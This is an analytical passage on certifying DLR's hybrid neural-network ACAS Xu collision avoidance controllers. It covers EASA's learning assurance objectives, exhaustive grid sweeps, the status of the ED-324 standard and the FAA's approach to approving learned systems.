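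The first problem is traceability. In ordinary avionics code, a reviewer can trace each line to the requirement behind it, and each requirement to the lines that implement it. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks consists of 13,305 numbers, none of which can be traced individually to a requirement.

Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is too easy to reach, as Cofer notes. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a single test case can reach 100%. The C code for a network is mostly loops of multiplications and additions, and its only real decision is whether a ReLU's input is positive. An ACAS Xu network makes that decision 300 times per run. Nearly every encounter will turn some neurons on and leave others off, so nearly any single test will run every line and both branches, as it would in a network with random weights.

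Two other difficulties are inputs missing from the training data and the move from the training computer to the aircraft's hardware. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from the working group writing the new standard, explains why applicants cannot rely on existing standards alone.

The hybrid controllers avoid part of the traceability problem because the sweep traces the advisory at each grid point to a table entry, although the network's individual weights remain untraceable.

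### EASA's objectives and DLR's answers

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper. Issue 02, published in 2024, covers the first two of EASA's three levels of automation. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 the person and system work as a team. EASA left Level 3, advanced automation, for later. Christensen and colleagues describe HCAS and VCAS as advising a pilot in European Class C airspace, and the pilot judges whether the manoeuvre is safe before flying it. That use fits the scope of Issue 02, but a drone that turned on its own after an ACAS Xu advisory might belong in Level 3.

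The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which requires applicants to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the result meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. The hybrid design fits the quoted words well, since the sweep identifies the errors and the exception table corrects them, but the other conditions are harder to satisfy.

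Christensen and colleagues give a claim for each of eleven of EASA's objectives, five of which matter most. Objectives marked LM concern the trained model, and those marked IMP concern the version that runs on the aircraft. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers design the learned component.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | What Christensen and colleagues claim |
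|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Quantifiable generalisation bounds | The gap is exactly zero for every valid grid point |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | The sweep compares every grid point with the table |
| IMP-11 | The same for the aircraft's version, integrated into its component | The sweep covers this too, and the manifest shows that every input has an answer |
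| LM-12 | Verification of stability across the whole operational design domain | The sweep includes all edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Verification of robustness in adverse conditions | The sweep covers everything inside the domain, and range checks detect the rest |

### A generalisation gap of zero

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training examples. Classical bounds contain a term of about √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the network's capacity. For ReLU networks, *d* is roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of parameters.

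For one of the 45 networks, with seven layers of weights, this gives a *d* of about 1.3 million. With the network's 2.7 million table points as examples, the term is about 0.7. Under the bound, a network with no errors on its examples could therefore still be wrong on 70% of new inputs. Reducing the term to 1% would take about 13 billion examples. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show why EASA notes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

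Christensen and colleagues use no statistics because the sweep covers every input. This result is much stronger than a statistical bound, provided that, as they put it, the input space can be meaningfully discretised.

The main dispute is whether the claim holds, which depends on the lookup method the standard prescribes. The claim is sound for nearest-point lookup, because the grid is then part of the requirement, but if the standard prescribes interpolation, the applicant has to justify the rounding separately.

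The same question decides whether DLR may train and test on the same data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects applicants to validate a model on independent datasets. The July 2026 FAA report on a learned runway alignment system, written by GE engineers, also calls for separate development and qualification data, unless the qualification data capture the foreseeable operating conditions completely. The DLR networks meet this condition when their inputs are rounded. But the report also assigns any pre-processing of the inputs, which would include rounding, to a separate component that needs its own verification. An authority that followed this reasoning would accept the data for the network but require separate verification of the rounding.

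EASA's proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, splits LM-04 into an objective that applicants address in advance (S-LM-06) and one that they address by verifying the trained model (SU-LM-14). Christensen and colleagues call the split advantageous because the sweep satisfies SU-LM-14, but they concede that the theoretical bounds are still too loose for S-LM-06 and offer no alternative. They could perhaps argue that an applicant knows before training that the gap will be zero, whatever the network learns, because every error goes into the exception table.

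### Requirements other than agreement with the table

For LM-10, the sweep is about as good as evidence can be, because it tests every valid input against a known right answer. But it tests only one requirement. EASA expects the verification for IMP-11 to cover all requirements allocated to the learned component, and a collision avoidance controller has others, such as a limit on running time.

IMP-11 also applies to the version integrated on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants must document every conversion of the model between training and the aircraft, and show that the conversion does not degrade its behaviour. If the hardware changes later, applicants must analyse which objectives to reassess. Compliance with IMP-11 remains a plan until someone repeats the sweep on avionics hardware.

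The repeat sweep should test the complete controller, including its rounding, exception search and network, and count its disagreements with the table. The sweep that builds the exception table tests only the networks. Testing the complete controller on every grid point would take about 45 seconds for HCAS and half an hour for VCAS at the speeds measured on the workstation's processor. Even at a millisecond per input, VCAS would take only ten hours.

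A larger gap is that the requirement belongs to a reduced system. Christensen and colleagues compare HCAS with the standard in ten respects, and HCAS fully covers only two of them, the bearing and the relative heading. VCAS fully covers none of its six. The standard's horizontal system also stores more about its previous advisory than HCAS, which has only five possible previous advisories. The standard's system stores the direction of the turn, a target track angle in six bits (64 values), reversals and coordination with the other aircraft. A perfect sweep of HCAS therefore can't show that an ACAS Xu controller meets its requirements.

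### Stability and robustness

Stability usually means that a small change in the input does not cause a disproportionate change in the output. A sweep that checks each grid point on its own doesn't test this, because it never compares neighbouring points. DLR's rounding keeps the advisory constant within each cell, but the advisory can change abruptly at the border between cells. The sweep accepts any such jump that the table also makes.

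Engineers could use the sweep data to answer the question with little extra work. HCAS has about 6.3 million pairs of neighbouring grid points, and a program could list those where the advisory is strong left at one point and strong right at the other. Some of these pairs are unavoidable, because the better turn has to switch sides somewhere near a head-on encounter. Engineers would have to decide which of the others are acceptable. If these jumps between left and right come from the table, changing them would mean departing from the requirement.

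On robustness, Christensen and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs can only come from outside the grid's limits, where range checks will detect them. However, range checks can't detect wrong values that fall within those limits. HCAS and VCAS assume that every aircraft carries ADS-B, which broadcasts the aircraft's own position. If an intruder's broadcast is off by 1,000 ft, its position still passes every range check, and the controller chooses its advisory for the reported position instead of the real one. DLR's networks also lack the scores that ACAS Xu needs to weight several state estimates, so a hybrid controller of this type may be less robust to sensor errors than the system it is meant to replace.

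Both objectives also depend on what the operational design domain includes. MLEAP, a research project on the approval of machine learning that EASA published in 2024, defined this domain for ACAS Xu and HCAS. Christensen and colleagues describe MLEAP's domain as the ranges of the network's inputs. Other researchers include weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues consider the two kinds of domain equivalent in the aspects that matter here, and use MLEAP's.

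A sweep of the grid covers all of MLEAP's domain, but not a wider domain that includes pilot reaction time. Reaction time can decide whether aircraft collide, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they modelled slow pilots in VCAS. An authority that included it in the domain would also want evidence about the closed loop.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, MLEAP also investigated how applicants might demonstrate the generalisation bounds of LM-04 and whether verification tools are practical. MLEAP was a research project, so its use of ACAS Xu as a case does not mean that any controller has been approved.

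### A mapping made by the developers

Christensen and colleagues wrote both the controllers and the account of how they meet EASA's objectives. They list the objectives as "fulfilled or partially addressed" without marking which are which, and they conclude that the framework satisfies a set of them by construction. Applicants always make the first case for their own product, and the authority normally tests that case, but the paper reports no assessment by EASA.

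The list also leaves out some of what EASA asks for. One omitted objective, LM-03, concerns the training environment, which applicants must qualify if they claim credit for it. The hybrid design has an advantage here because the sweep finds the errors of a badly trained network just as well as those of a good one, so the training need not be trusted. The sweep program must be trusted instead. If a programming error made it skip a tenth of the grid, the exception table would look complete, but the controller would still contain unknown errors. An authority would probably ask for this program to be qualified, or for a second, independently written program to repeat the check.

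EASA also wants explanations and recorded data. Engineers need enough insight to justify the model's behaviour, users need to understand its outputs, and investigators need records after an accident. A hybrid controller could easily record whether the network or the exception table gave each advisory, but it would be harder to explain to a pilot why that advisory was given. The original table at least has scores that show how close the second-best advisory was, but networks trained only on the best advisory discard those scores.

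### The European rules in late 2026

Christensen and colleagues still use the published Issue 02 as their reference. The proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance from machine learning to artificial intelligence in general and renumbers the objectives. It was still open for consultation when they wrote, so its text may change. They find a counterpart in it for each objective on their list, but are waiting for EASA to finish it before doing a full new mapping.

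EASA sets out its expectations in concept papers, which are not regulations. It can already apply these papers to individual projects through special conditions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has done so for several manufacturers and suppliers. In 2025 they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

The binding framework is to come from RMT.0742, a rulemaking task required by the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA published a first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In September it had not yet responded to the comments, and a second proposal was to follow.

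EASA wants to draw on ED-324 / ARP6983, the standard that EUROCAE and SAE are writing together. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main worry is whether it will be ready in time. The publication date has moved repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard by 31 December 2025, and it opened the draft for comment that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. In October 2026, the responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in June 2027.

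Publishing the standard may not help a collision avoidance system much. The first issue covers only items at assurance levels C and D, which are lower levels; level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic. The working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA has also said it will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at level A or B.

The exclusion of levels A and B from both documents is probably the greatest near-term obstacle for the hybrid design. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong ACAS X advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency. If the authorities assign the networks to level A or B for that reason, the controller falls outside both documents, however good its evidence is. The applicant also cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system, since EASA requires the full rigour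 of the level assigned to the network.

An applicant might try to avoid the new rules instead. DO-178C mentions exhaustive input testing as an alternative method for simple, isolated components whose inputs can be bounded. Rounding gives DLR's controllers a finite number of inputs, and the sweep tests all of them. It is uncertain whether an authority would regard 40 trained networks as a simple component.

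### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA works from individual applications towards general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses the existing framework wherever that is adequate and starts with low-criticality functions. It distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after approval, from learning systems, which keep changing. The FAA plans to approve learned systems first, and these include the hybrid controllers.

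Collins Aerospace has already used this route for a neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to the pilot. The function resembles ACAS Xu compression in that a compact network replaces a computation too heavy for the aircraft. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that records how such evidence can show compliance. The function has level D because it only advises the pilot, who always makes the decision. Cofer, who co-wrote this account with two others, works for Collins.

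The FAA has reservations about ED-324. It considers the draft too concerned with how developers work and not enough with the finished product. It has named six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The hybrid controllers' evidence meets them unevenly:

| Characteristic | What it measures | Evidence from DLR's controllers |
|---|---|---|
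| Precision | Agreement with the expected output | Complete at the grid points |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operating conditions | The sweep inside, range checks outside |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Zero at the grid points, unknown between them |
| Level of confidence | Statistical confidence in the output | Exact counts at the grid points, nothing between them |
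| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Not measured |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Complete for HCAS and VCAS, not for the standards' full ranges |

The sweep tests the network itself, however it was trained, so it fits the FAA's emphasis on the product better than it fits a standard built around the development process. The sweep would still have to run on the deployed system.

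The FAA has sponsored research on systems of the highest criticality but has not issued guidance for them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, includes collision avoidance among the promising applications but finds that it is uncertain how to certify them with confidence. The July 2026 report sketches an argument for a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The engineers used a small published model trained on 179,327 simulated images. On test images, its average loss was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daylight conditions and 15.7 at night.

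The argument rests on three claims, known as the Overarching Properties. The stated requirements must capture what the users want, the system must meet them, and any part that the requirements do not call for must have no unacceptable effect. The last claim is the difficult one for a neural network, because engineers cannot always tell which part of it serves which requirement. The report lists everything the network could do wrong and finds a remedy for each, either in the component itself or downstream. Camera images vary endlessly, so there may always be one that the network gets wrong, and nothing inside the component can detect this. The flight management system therefore announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

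A hybrid ACAS Xu controller has an easier task. It has a finite number of possible inputs after rounding, so engineers can list every wrong advisory and correct it before the first flight. The report's remedy is also limited, since two networks that make the same mistake would not trigger the announcement. The report calls the redundancy a notional example and says that several questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate its arguments. It also states that it is not FAA policy, so it gives an applicant with a level A network a way to organise evidence, but not a means of compliance that the FAA has agreed to.

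### Evidence offered and evidence accepted

The authorities have accepted the ACAS Xu table as part of a standard, and the FAA has accepted a means of compliance for Collins's altitude network. Developers have put forward the 2021 and 2022 assurance cases and DLR's mapping as evidence. Christensen and colleagues do not claim certification credit, which is an authority's agreement to count the sweep towards one of its objectives.

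They do cite research that takes learned systems, including a network that recognises runway signs, through conventional development processes up to level C. This too shows what researchers consider feasible, but not what an authority would approve. They also cite a review of certification methods that concludes no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

The FAA's roadmap offers a possible starting point, because it lists drones and cargo flights among the lower-risk settings where the industry can gain experience, and ACAS Xu is a system for drones. A developer could ask for an issue paper on a hybrid controller for a restricted operation and submit documents like those from Collins. DLR has most of these documents for HCAS and VCAS. But the other aircraft in an encounter may carry passengers, so a wrong advisory is not necessarily a minor failure just because the drone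 is small and has no one on board.
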